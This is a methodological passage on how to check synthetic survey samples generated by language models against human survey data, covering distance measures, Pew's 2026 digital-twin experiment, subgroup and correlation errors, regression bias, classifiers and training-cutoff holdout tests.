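On abortion, the human running totals are 23, 60 and 88, and those for Opus are 13, 62 and 99. The gaps are 10, 2 and 11 points, so W is about 0.23. This means synthetic respondents would have to move an average of 0.23 steps along the scale to match the human distribution, using the rearrangement that requires the least total movement. The measure's weakness is that it treats all steps as equal. Moving from "legal in most cases" to "illegal in most cases" counts the same as moving from "legal in all" to "legal in most", though only the first changes which side the person is on.

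The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest of those gaps, max |Pₖ − Qₖ|, or 0.11 here. It is the largest error a reader could make by splitting the scale at a single point, but it does not reflect the gaps at the other points. In the European study of attitudes to AI by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, it barely differed between the four language models on the index of general attitudes, ranging from 0.23 to 0.27, whereas their Wasserstein distances ranged from 0.12 to 0.25. The usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov significance test also assumes continuous answers, and it misses many real differences on a four-point scale.

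To check whether the synthetic answers are too similar to one another, which neither distance measures, a researcher can number the answers from 1 to 4 and divide the synthetic standard deviation by the human one. The Opus average is very close to the human average (2.24 against 2.27), but the ratio is 0.71, so the Opus answers vary less than the human ones. A ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee accuracy. On the index of AI's effects on working life, Grok's ratio was 0.97, the best of the four models, but its average was 0.42 points too low and its Wasserstein distance was the largest.

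The simplest measure is the number of answers that no synthetic respondent chose. It reveals missing opinions that barely affect an average, but it depends on sample size. Even a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of missing an answer that 1% of the population gives. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* flags options chosen by more than 5% of people but fewer than 1% of synthetic respondents, a more sensible rule for small samples.

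The table applies all of these to the abortion question. The last column shows a dummy sample in which a quarter of respondents pick each answer, as if everyone had guessed at random.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | Equal quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (points) | 10.5 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| Total variation | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Kullback–Leibler, human to synthetic (nats) | infinite | 0.11 | 0.08 |
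| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| Wasserstein (answer steps) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.19 |
| Unused answers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the "legal" total (points) | +2 | −12 | −10 |

Random guessing beats both models on the first four measures. Opus is best on the measures that use running totals, because most of its errors are between neighbouring answers on the same side of the issue. This makes Opus the better choice for a newspaper that wants to know which side is ahead, but neither model is reliable for a campaign looking for people with uncompromising views. For ordered answers, it is useful to report the Wasserstein distance, the ratio of standard deviations and any unused answers together, next to the same figures for a dummy sample. For unordered answers, total variation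 is the easiest distance to interpret.

Some studies don't compare distributions. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) gave several models the profiles of 1,482 Chileans from a face-to-face survey and scored the answers one person at a time. On questions about trust in institutions, accuracy exceeded 0.90 in the best cases. But a model can also score highly by giving everyone the most common answer, and the paper itself calls for additional distributional tests.

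### Equal shares and the order of the options

That a random guesser can look representative is an old problem in this field. Santurkar and colleagues built a set of 1,498 questions from Pew surveys and compared nine language models with 60 groups of Americans. They read the probabilities of the answer options directly from each model and scored each question as

alignment = 1 − W / (K − 1),

so that 1 means a perfect match. They left out refusals and compared those separately. By this score, the typical model was about as far from the American public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

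A high score can be misleading. On the abortion question, Opus would score 0.92, but assigning 25% to each of the four answers would score 0.91. In the study itself, ada, an early and small OpenAI model, scored 0.82 with political moderates, while the far more capable text-davinci-003 scored 0.71. Training on human feedback had made text-davinci-003 concentrate its probability on single answers, including more than 99% approval of Joe Biden.

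*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) offers an explanation for such patterns. The study put questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to 43 models and found that the order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. Models tended, for example, to choose the option labelled A. Randomising the order moved every model's answers towards equal shares. If a model always picks the first of four options, and each option comes first a quarter of the time, each will receive 25% of the answers. Randomising spreads the bias evenly over the options but adds no information about people. The models then seemed to best represent whichever groups had answers closest to equal shares.

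Santurkar and colleagues reported that their results held up when they changed the order of the options, so the problem may be worse for some surveys and scores than for others. The models in both studies are now old, and most of the prompts didn't describe a specific person. Recent models with detailed personas tend to have the opposite fault. In Pew's experiment, GPT-5.1 estimated that 100% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, when the true figure was 69%.

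Lopsided answers can still depend on the order of the options. Pew Research Center gave each synthetic respondent the options in the same order as the corresponding human, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't remove any effect that order has on the model alone. A simple check is to run every profile twice, once with the scale reversed, and compute the total variation between the two runs. If reversing the scale moves 15% of the answers and repeating the run unchanged moves only 2%, the order causes most of the movement. Averaging the two orders will cancel some of the bias, but a model that always chose the first option would then put half its answers at each end of the scale.

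### How much difference to expect by chance

Distances can't be negative, so two samples from the same population will almost always be some distance apart. If n and m are the numbers of respondents in the two samples, the average total variation between them is roughly

0.40 × √(1/n + 1/m) × Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

Two random samples of 500 from a population split evenly between four answers differ by about 4.4 percentage points of total variation on average. With ten equally popular answers, they differ by 7.6 points. Two random samples of 50 from Pew's human distribution on abortion would differ by about 13 points, so the 21-point distance for Opus would be much less remarkable with samples that small.

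A split-half baseline measures this noise without a formula. It is the distance between two random halves of the human respondents, averaged over perhaps a thousand random splits. The researcher should compare the synthetic sample with human samples of the same size as the halves, because larger samples are less noisy. If 1,000 people's answers divide evenly among four options, the halves differ by about 4.4 points, but the full human sample would typically be only 2.2 points from a perfect and very large synthetic sample. A synthetic sample 4 points from the full human sample would therefore be within the split-half baseline, even though most of that distance would be real error.

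The bootstrap estimates how uncertain a result is. The researcher draws 1,000 people from her 1,000 human respondents with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She recomputes the result, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. She should draw whole respondents with their survey weights, because one person's answers to different questions are related.

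The bootstrap works well for quantities that can be positive or negative, such as the error in one share, but less well for distances, because each redrawn sample adds noise. If a synthetic sample were perfect and very large, a human sample of 500 would be about 3.1 points away from it on an even four-way split, and the redrawn samples would be about 4.4 points away. The bootstrap range would hardly ever reach zero, so a test that required it to include zero would reject almost every synthetic sample, even a perfect one. Comparing the distance with a split-half baseline avoids this mistake.

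### Pew's experiment of 2026

The most thorough public comparison of a synthetic sample with a high-quality survey is Pew's, published in September 2026. Pew built digital twins of panel members who had answered three surveys: 6,700 people from January, 3,398 from March and 4,981 from April. It used Claude Opus 4.6 on a "low reasoning" setting, which limits how much reasoning the model generates before it answers.

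According to Pew Research Center, each twin's profile contained demographic facts, past votes and 71 other answers from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. GPT-5.1 also wrote an "expert reflection" on each person, a short text in the voice of a social scientist about what the profile implied. The twin then answered one question at a time, with its earlier answers added to the prompt. Pew generated the March and April answers within about a week of the human surveys, so public opinion had little time to change.

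Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* reports an average error of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. On about 28% of questions the average error exceeded 15 points. Chance can explain very little of this: the margin of sampling error for a similar panel survey of 3,488 people in June 2026 was 1.8 points, according to Pew Research Center. The errors by group, averaged over the three surveys, were as follows:

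| Group | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 16.1 |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 13.6 |
| White | 12.5 |
| Hispanic | 13.9 |
| Black | 15.1 |
| Asian | 13.5 |

Smaller human groups have noisier benchmarks, which inflates their errors slightly. That can't account for the result for Republicans, who make up a large part of the sample. Some misses were enormous: 97% of synthetic Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, against 43% of real ones. (How to test differences between groups is a subject of its own.)

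The error was about the same in the January survey (11.3 points) as in the April survey (11.2), so there is no sign that Pew's use of the January survey to choose its configuration made the January results look too good. The error was larger in the March survey, at 14.7 points.

#### Too little variety

Pew Research Center found that people used every answer option on every question in the three surveys, but 47% of the questions in the synthetic version had at least one option that no respondent chose. At least one option had less than 1% support on 1% of the human questions and 66% of the synthetic ones.

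The synthetic respondents usually avoided the ends of a scale. None of them thought "honest" described President Trump very well, for example. The same thing happened with questions about everyday life, where nobody has a party line to follow (figures in per cent):

| Trouble falling asleep | Every day | Most days | Some days | Rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 14 | 36 | 33 | 10 |
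| Synthetic | 0 | 1 | 77 | 21 | 0 |

If the answers are numbered from 1 to 5, the averages are 3.27 for humans and 3.20 for the synthetic sample, but the synthetic standard deviation is only 0.42 times the human one. A health researcher could use the synthetic sample to estimate the average but would find almost no insomniacs in it. Synthetic answers didn't always cluster towards the middle, however. On a list of 13 national issues, the synthetic respondents called several a "very big problem" considerably more often than people did.

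Other studies have found the same lack of variety with other models. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports that individual synthetic respondents used a narrower part of the response scale when answering a series of questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) tested whether running the model again would restore the missing variety. It created 14,000 synthetic respondents from European Social Survey participants in 28 countries and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions. Repeated runs produced only 12% as much variation as real people show around the answers their profiles predict.

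Suppose profiles explain 30% of the variance in people's answers and a model reproduces that part perfectly. If the model adds only 12% of the remaining 70%, its answers will have about 38% of the human variance, and their standard deviation will be about 0.62 times the human one.

#### Too much knowledge and too little doubt

Pew Research Center found that synthetic respondents chose "not sure" 4% of the time on opinion questions that offered it, while people chose it 16% of the time. This happened even though Pew had told the model in its prompt that people may not know about a topic or may get facts wrong. Many researchers drop "not sure" before calculating a distance because it has no place on the scale. Doing so would hide this error, so they should compare the shares of "not sure" separately.

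On 13 questions of fact, people were right about half the time and synthetic respondents about 80% of the time. For example, 98% of synthetic respondents correctly said that the US First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of people. When synthetic respondents didn't give the right answer, they almost always chose "not sure" rather than a wrong answer. Real people are often confidently wrong, so a synthetic sample like this would be useless for measuring misconceptions.

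#### Misses on current events

Between January and April 2026, approval of Trump fell from 37% to 34% among Americans but stayed at 46% in the synthetic sample. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) traces most of the error to Republicans, whose approval had fallen to 69%, compared with 88% among their synthetic twins. The synthetic figures for Democrats were nearly right.

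Several questions about recent events went wrong in a similar way (figures in per cent):

| Statement | Human | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 38 | 17 |
| Approve of the American strikes on Iran | 36 | 48 |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25 | 3 |
| Have heard a little about data centres | 49 | 94 |

On the more than 120 questions that Pew had also asked in earlier years, the model's average error was 12 points, the same as for the survey as a whole, regardless of how much opinion had changed. This suggests that a lack of recent information doesn't explain the errors, which can be checked by testing the model only on surveys conducted after its training data ends.

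#### A different model, a different public

Pew repeated the January survey with GPT-5.1 and got an average error of 13.3 points, against 11.4 for Opus in the same comparison. Although the averages were similar, GPT favoured the ends of scales and Opus favoured the middle. Both models estimated that nearly all Americans were worried about the price of petrol, but GPT put most of them at "very concerned" and Opus put most at "somewhat concerned". Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 65% approved of him very strongly, but Opus estimated 46% and GPT estimated 88%. The models also disagreed about whether most Republicans viewed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, favourably. In fact 74% did, while Opus estimated 85% and GPT estimated that 63% viewed him unfavourably.

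The two models also did well on almost entirely different questions. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which a model's average error was at most five points. GPT met that threshold on a question about face coverings for immigration officers, where Opus was off by 21 points. Both models met it on whether people have a retirement account. Pew found no topic or type of question on which either model was consistently better, so a researcher can't use a new question's topic to choose between them.

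#### What newer models might change

Pew simulated people one by one, but it acknowledges that asking a model directly for the share of Americans who hold an opinion generally gives more accurate totals. It also says that newer models could do better, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Park and colleagues used for their interview-based twins. No one seems to have published a rerun of Pew's questions on these models, so the 12-point error is for Opus 4.6 in this configuration and may overstate the error of the best sample someone could build today.

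The closest thing to a newer test comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the company's attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The twins reproduced overall opinion on a few prominent partisan questions but failed on almost everything else. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that synthetic data had a root mean squared error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties in 14 races, compared with 6.4 for averages of ordinary polls from the same day. Synthetic data did worse even though elections should suit it better than most subjects, because pollsters publish so much about them. The gap is much narrower than Pew's results might suggest, but a campaign with free access to the polling averages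 would have gained nothing from the synthetic data.

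## Checking subgroups and the relations between answers

The measures in the previous section compare one question at a time, so they don't depend on which respondents gave which answers. Suppose a city asks its residents whether to charge drivers who enter the centre and whether to build more cycle lanes. Half of the residents say yes to each question, and so do half of the synthetic respondents. The combinations of answers could still be very different (figures in per cent, except the correlation):

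| Respondents | Yes to both | Charge only | Lanes only | No to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 0.40 |
| Synthetic | 48 | 2 | 2 | 48 | 0.92 |

The synthetic sample scores perfectly on both questions by every measure of distance. But a council looking for a compromise would conclude from it that almost nobody wants the lanes without the charge, when 15% of residents do. The council would also expect 96% of the people who support the charge to support the lanes, but 70% do.

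A synthetic sample can match the share of people who gave each answer and still get the relations between answers wrong. When two questions each split people evenly, the correlation between them can be anything from −1 to 1. If a researcher takes a real survey and shuffles the answers to each question separately across respondents, every share stays the same but the links between answers disappear. The number of pairs to check rises quickly with the length of the questionnaire, from 45 for 10 questions to 2,278 for 68.

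### Group averages and gaps

Most users care about the relation between an answer and a characteristic, such as age or party. To check it, a researcher computes the error in each group and in the gap between groups. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the total but add up in the gap. If a synthetic sample puts support six points too high among women and six points too low among men, the total will be about right and the gap will be off by 12 points.

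For Verasight's report *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the profiles of 1,500 real respondents. On approval of Trump, the synthetic shares were off by only four points on average. But 85% of synthetic Black respondents disapproved of him, compared with 70% of real ones, and about a fifth of the real people who disapproved had synthetic counterparts who approved. Morris reports an average error of eight points across demographic groups, while Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* gives more than ten points for the same result. The company's January 2026 report adds that errors reached 30 points in the smallest groups. Some of this error is noise in the human data. A national sample of 1,500 typically includes fewer than 200 Black adults, so the 70% figure for real respondents could easily be off by six or seven points.

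Verasight's strongest pipeline, from June 2026, had an average error of 6.6 points overall, but 10.4 among independents, 11.7 among Republicans and 13.8 among Democrats. This time the synthetic parties were too similar, with Republicans not far enough to the right and Democrats not far enough to the left. The way Verasight built the profiles may be partly responsible. It used separate statistical models to predict each synthetic person's party, ideology and past vote, which could weaken the links between the three before the language model answered any questions.

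One model can exaggerate some gaps between groups and shrink others. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that, on the index of workplace uses of AI, GPT-4.1 mini roughly halved the differences between age groups and multiplied those between education groups by 2.4. So a researcher can't correct all the gaps by scaling them by the same factor.

Simulated answers don't always exaggerate the differences between groups. *Plausible but Not Valid* changed one detail at a time in the profiles of Lithuanian employees and measured how far the simulated answers moved. Changing a person's role between manager and non-manager moved them by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, less than the real difference of 0.44.

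Synthetic group averages can correlate highly with real ones and still exaggerate the gaps between groups, as Grok's did for education groups. A high correlation can also arise by chance when there are few groups. Two unrelated sets of three averages will correlate above 0.98 about 6% of the time.

### Variety within groups

Researchers should compare the standard deviations of synthetic and human answers within each group as well as overall, because a synthetic sample can match the overall spread while exaggerating the differences between groups. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other support a policy, but the synthetic figures are 95% and 5%. Overall support is 50% in both samples, so the overall standard deviation is also the same. But party accounts for 4% of the variance in the human answers and 81% in the synthetic ones. The ratio of the synthetic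 standard deviation to the human one is 1 overall and 0.44 within each party.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found both distortions. They took the profiles of 7,530 people who had answered the ANES in 2016 or 2020 and had ChatGPT 3.5 answer 30 times as each person. Each time, it rated from 0 to 100 how warmly the person felt towards 11 political, racial and religious groups. The overall averages were close to the human ones. However, synthetic partisans' ratings of parties and ideological groups differed from those of real partisans by 10 to 20 points and were usually more hostile. The synthetic answers for people with similar profiles also varied far too little.

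These two errors could lead a researcher to recruit far too few people for a study. Suppose she wants to test whether Americans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. In the human data, it grew by 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, so she needs 129 people for an 80% chance of detecting the change. In the synthetic data, it grew by 12.5 points with a standard deviation of 16.1, so 16 people would seem to be enough. With 16 real people, her chance of detecting the 7.8-point change would be only about 15%.

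A model can also misrepresent a group in a way that no multiple-choice question would reveal. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that models portray groups as outsiders see them. People rarely state their race or gender when they write online, so text that mentions a group is often about its members rather than by them. A model prompted to "speak from the perspective of a blind person" may therefore draw on what sighted people write about blindness.

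To test this, they recruited 3,200 people and compared three kinds of written answer: people describing their own group's views, outsiders imitating that group, and four language models given the group's identity. They then measured whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. On the question of what life in America is like for the group, the models' answers as White people were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons (four models, six measures), as were 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

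This happened for only some of the 16 identities tested, and not when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to those answers. The second claim, that models flatten groups, held much more widely. On nearly every measure, for every model and group, synthetic answers were less varied than human ones. When sorted into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Participants categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models', which could explain some of that difference, but measures based on the text itself also found less variety in the models' answers.

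Two remedies helped a little. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied, but GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers were as varied as people's. The study used models from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to last as long as developers train models to predict online text, and Pew's results suggest that flattening has lasted. The comparison with outsiders' imitations needs to be repeated on current models.

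### Correlations between answers

To compare the links between many questions, the researcher computes the correlation for every pair, once for the human sample and once for the synthetic one. This gives two matrices of the same size. Ordinary correlations suit ordered scales and yes-or-no answers. For unordered options she can use Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the combinations of answers depart from what unrelated questions would produce, n is the number of respondents, and k is the number of options in whichever question has fewer. In the city example, V is 0.40 for humans and 0.92 for the synthetic sample, the same as the correlations. V can't be negative, so it doesn't show the direction of a relationship. Small samples also inflate it. Two unrelated questions with four options each give a V of about 0.12 with 200 respondents and 0.05 with 1,000.

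The simplest distance between the two matrices is the average absolute difference between matching entries. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, instead correlate the entries of one matrix with those of the other. They point out that this measure does not detect a uniform rise in the correlations. If every synthetic correlation were exactly twice the human one, the score would still be 1. It is best to report both measures, along with the average correlation in each sample.

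Coding errors can badly distort these checks. Many questionnaires include some statements worded in the opposite direction, so that agreeing with them means disliking the subject. Researchers reverse these answers before analysing them. In their earlier study, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reversed the answers to 13 such questions for the humans but not for the models. Correcting this error changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion.

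How the answers were generated affects how they are linked. If X is a respondent's profile, the covariance between two answers has two parts:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Cov(E[Y₁ | X], E[Y₂ | X]) + E[Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | X)]

Part of the link between two answers comes from the profile. For example, older people may tend to oppose both the charge and the lanes. The rest comes from differences among people with identical profiles, some of whom just like cycling. When software puts each question to the model in a separate call, only the profile connects a synthetic respondent's answers, so this second part is zero. Verasight used separate calls in its January 2026 study and suggested that a single session per respondent might give more consistent answers.

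Some evidence suggests that models reproduce the correlations between human answers better when they answer the questions together. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 47 models that answered 68 questions in one piece of text, and 14 "decision models", a new type that writes no text and returns a separate set of probabilities for each question. Thirty-three of the 47 text models reproduced the pattern of human correlations better than any decision model did. However, the two types also received different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

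Answers from separate calls can be too strongly correlated as well as too weakly. If the profile almost determines every answer the model gives, the profile alone can produce a correlation of 0.92. This is another reason to check how much answers vary within groups before looking at correlations.

### Scales and factors

Psychologists often measure an attitude by averaging the answers to several questions. The average means something only if the answers tend to go together, and Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of whether they do. For k questions with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is

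α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If human answers to five questions have an average correlation of 0.3, Cronbach's alpha is 0.68. If the synthetic correlations average 0.6, it is 0.88. Someone who tested a draft questionnaire on the synthetic sample would mistake a mediocre scale for a very reliable one. The synthetic alpha should therefore be close to the human one, and a higher value should be counted as an error.

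Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations. Each question has a loading, which says how strongly it reflects a trait. Tucker's φ compares human loadings a with synthetic loadings b:

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

A φ of 1 means the loadings are in the same proportions, but values close to 1 are easy to reach. If four questions have human loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and the synthetic loadings are in exactly the reverse order, φ is still 0.94. *Plausible but Not Valid* therefore shuffled the questions repeatedly to see what values arise by chance. On a 17-question scale of engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models tested did no better than the shuffled versions.

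A correct factor structure doesn't guarantee realistic respondents. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five language models answered a well-known questionnaire about how students manage their own learning. Gemini's answers, followed closely by Claude's, best matched the four factors that earlier research had found in people. But only one model's answers varied substantially; the rest clustered around the average.

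### Regression coefficients

A regression estimates how an outcome changes with some predictor Z, such as income. Accurate answers can still give the wrong result, because what matters is whether the errors are related to Z. Let Ỹ = Y + ε, where Y is the real answer, Ỹ the synthetic one and ε the error. Then

slope of Ỹ on Z = Cov(Z, Y) / Var(Z) + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z).

The true slope is Cov(Z, Y) / Var(Z), and everything else is bias. An error that is the same for everyone does not affect the slope, however large it is.

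Suppose that half of graduates and half of non-graduates support a policy. A model predicts 90% of the answers in each group correctly, but all its errors turn graduates into supporters and non-graduates into opponents. Its answers will show 60% support among graduates and 40% among non-graduates, a gap of 20 points that doesn't exist. With 1,000 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 14 to 26 points.

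Even random errors in yes-or-no answers can shrink the difference between groups. If true support is 70% in one group and 30% in another, and a model flips a random tenth of the answers, the shares become 66% and 34%. The gap falls from 40 points to 32 because the first group has more supporters to flip and the second has more opponents.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated this problem for researchers who use language models to label documents and then run a regression on the labels. The labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. That figure depends on how they set up the simulation, and other patterns of error would give other figures. A bias of about 2.2 standard errors is enough to produce it. If the number of documents quadrupled and the bias stayed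 the same, the intervals would be half as wide and would contain the truth less than 1% of the time. (Methods that remove this bias with a small number of human answers come later.)

To validate regression results, the researcher runs the same regression on the human and synthetic answers and compares the signs and sizes of the coefficients. She can also count how often the synthetic 95% intervals contain the human estimates. The target is about 83%, the rate expected for two equally large random samples of people. It is lower than 95% because the human estimates are uncertain too.

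Bisbee and colleagues ran 22 such comparisons, one for each of the 11 groups in each of the two years. The predictors were the characteristics given to the model in the profiles. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly between human and synthetic data, and 32% of those, or about 15% of all coefficients, had the opposite sign.

The results were best for ideology and party, though the model overstated the effect of party. They were much worse for characteristics such as age, gender and income. With thousands of respondents, some of the significant differences may be too small to matter. But 48% of coefficients differed significantly, compared with about 5% expected between two random samples of Americans, and the coefficients with reversed signs would have led to opposite conclusions.

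Newer models with richer profiles have done better on a looser test. When D'Ecclesiis and colleagues ranked predictors, the top ten from each model's synthetic answers shared at least seven with the top ten from the human answers. Such rankings would help a researcher decide what to include in a questionnaire, but they don't show how large each effect is.

More complex analyses can go wrong in more ways. A mediation analysis tests whether one thing affects another through a third, for example whether attitudes to change affect people's work by making them more engaged. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested seven such paths that had no significant effect in the human data, and four of them were significant in the synthetic samples. It also trained regressions on synthetic answers and used them to predict real people's answers. The predictions were worse than guessing the average for everyone (an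 R² of −0.14), while regressions trained on human answers explained 28% of the variance.

### A classifier that tells humans from synthetic respondents

All these checks require the researcher to know what to look for, but a classifier can pick up differences she didn't anticipate. The classifier is a statistical model that she trains to tell human records from synthetic ones and then tests on records it hasn't seen. The usual measure of its performance is the AUC, the probability that it gives a random synthetic record a higher score for being synthetic than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

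In the city example, a classifier given the answers to only one of the questions scores 0.5. One given both can learn that mixed answers suggest a human, and it scores 0.63, but it has to be able to use combinations of answers. A logistic regression that adds up a separate contribution from each answer would stay at 0.5. If the synthetic respondents are digital twins, each person and her twin should go together into either the training data or the test data, so that the classifier can't exploit the match.

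In *Plausible but Not Valid*, a simple classifier distinguished every model's answers from human ones, with a median AUC of 0.99. Each answer may seem plausible to a human reader, but a whole record is much easier to identify as synthetic. A high AUC alone isn't a reason to reject a synthetic sample, since the classifier may have picked up a difference that doesn't affect the planned analysis. Checking which answers the classifier relied on can help determine whether the difference matters.

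### How many people each check needs

The table gives rough numbers of human respondents, assuming random samples. Surveys that need heavy weighting require more.

| Check | What the researcher gets | Human respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two groups | 80% chance that a correct gap passes at ±5 points | 1,700 in each group |
| Spread within a group | Standard deviation to within 10% | 200 in each group |
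| One correlation | To within 0.1 | 300 to 400 |
| Alpha for five questions | To within about 0.06 | 300 |
| Factor structure | Fairly stable loadings | Several hundred |
| Regression on a yes-or-no predictor | 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations | 800 |
| Classifier | AUC to within 0.05, if it is near 0.5 | 300, besides those used for training |

Many published comparisons are smaller than this. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored samples of 100 synthetic respondents against 263 employees on shares, correlations, reliability, mediation and group differences. A second sample of 100 real people, scored the same way, did worse than the best language models. They concluded that with samples this small, the score can't rank models against real respondents. In the same data, 81% of the comparisons between demographic groups had too few people to detect a difference smaller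 than 0.3 standard deviations. If a model and the human data disagree on the sign of one of those differences, the human figure may be the wrong one.

### Whether richer profiles and fine-tuning help

Defenders of synthetic samples reply that many of these failures come from thin profiles and general-purpose models. They have a point about the profiles. Bisbee and colleagues found much larger errors in feelings towards political groups when they left politics out of the profiles. In the Lithuanian study, a regression trained on 163 real people, using the 11 facts in each profile, predicted individuals only 1% better than the overall frequencies did. No language model could be expected to do much better with the same facts. Park and colleagues' interviews, which contain far more information, clearly improved predictions of individuals.

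Adding information to the prompt doesn't reliably improve the results. When Morris included 50 real respondents' profiles and answers, the average error rose from 4 to 6 points, and the correlation between real and synthetic subgroup results fell from 0.93 to 0.81. Verasight later switched to a newer model and added voting records and a political attitude, which improved the estimates for the congressional vote but worsened those for Trump's approval. Having the model reason through each profile before answering reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Adding current news made the results worse on most questions, because the model used the national picture to decide how every individual should answer.

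Changing the prompt or using a newer model hasn't made the relations between simulated answers match those in human data. *Plausible but Not Valid* gave models the complete answers of some real respondents as examples, and separately instructed them to avoid typical biases. Neither method closed the gap. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten families of models. In five families, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain. The newest release didn't score higher by that much in any family.

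Fine-tuning more plausibly addresses the cause, since the model learns from real combinations of characteristics and answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite studies in which it brought the distribution of answers closer to that of human groups. They also cite Kim and Lee, who fine-tuned a model on past waves of the GSS. The model predicted missing answers well when other people had answered the same question, but less well when nobody had been asked it. Fine-tuning is therefore most promising for filling gaps in an existing survey. A company that wants to ask something new would still need to test the model on questions whose answers were not available when it was trained.

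## Testing on surveys newer than the model

A temporal holdout tests a model on answers that people gave, or that first became public, after its training data ended. Suppose a company compares a synthetic sample with a survey from 2022 and finds errors of only two points. The model may be good at simulating people, or its training data may have included a news report of the survey's results. A survey from after the training cutoff can help the company tell which, but only if the company gets the dates right.

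### The procedure

1. Establish when the model's training data ended, including any later fine-tuning.
2. Add a buffer of at least a month, because cutoff dates are imprecise.
3. Choose human surveys whose results first became public after the buffer, and note when the interviews took place.
4. Freeze the configuration, the baselines and the pass mark, and switch off web search.
5. Generate the synthetic answers and store them with a date, if possible before the human results come out.
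6. Compare the errors with those on older questions that have similar topics, answer options, populations and sample sizes.

The older questions need to be similar to the newer ones because the size of an error depends partly on the question and on how many people answered it.

It's safest to collect the model's predictions before anyone has answered the survey, because the results can't be in the training data if they don't exist yet. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes a study in which GPT-4 made its predictions months before the participants saw the questions.

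Web search has to be off because the model could use it to look up the published results. Many chat products search automatically, so the researcher should use the developer's API and check that no search tool is active. If she plans to use search in the real study, she can leave it on for the test but restrict it to pages from before the interviews. She should still read what it returns, since websites often add new results to old pages.

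Fine-tuning can add data from long after a model's original cutoff, so the cutoff that matters is the date of the newest data from any stage of training. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. If a model's general training ended in 2023 but someone fine-tuned it on answers from 2025, a survey from 2024 is no longer a safe holdout.

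### The date of the interviews and the date of publication

Months or years can pass between a survey's fieldwork, when people answer the questions, and the publication of its results. What a test can show depends on where the cutoff falls relative to these two dates:

| Fieldwork | First results | Could the training data contain the results? | Could it cover the events of the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
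| Before the cutoff | Before the cutoff | Yes | Yes |
| Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | No | Yes |
| After the cutoff | After the cutoff | No | No |

If a model does worse on surveys in the second row than on similar surveys in the first, a likely reason is that it memorised results from the first. If it does worse in the third row than in the second, its knowledge of the world is probably out of date. The third row is closest to ordinary use, since a company that wants to know what people think next month can only use a model trained before then. Surveys in the second row are harder to find because pollsters usually publish quickly, but academic surveys often take many months to release their data.

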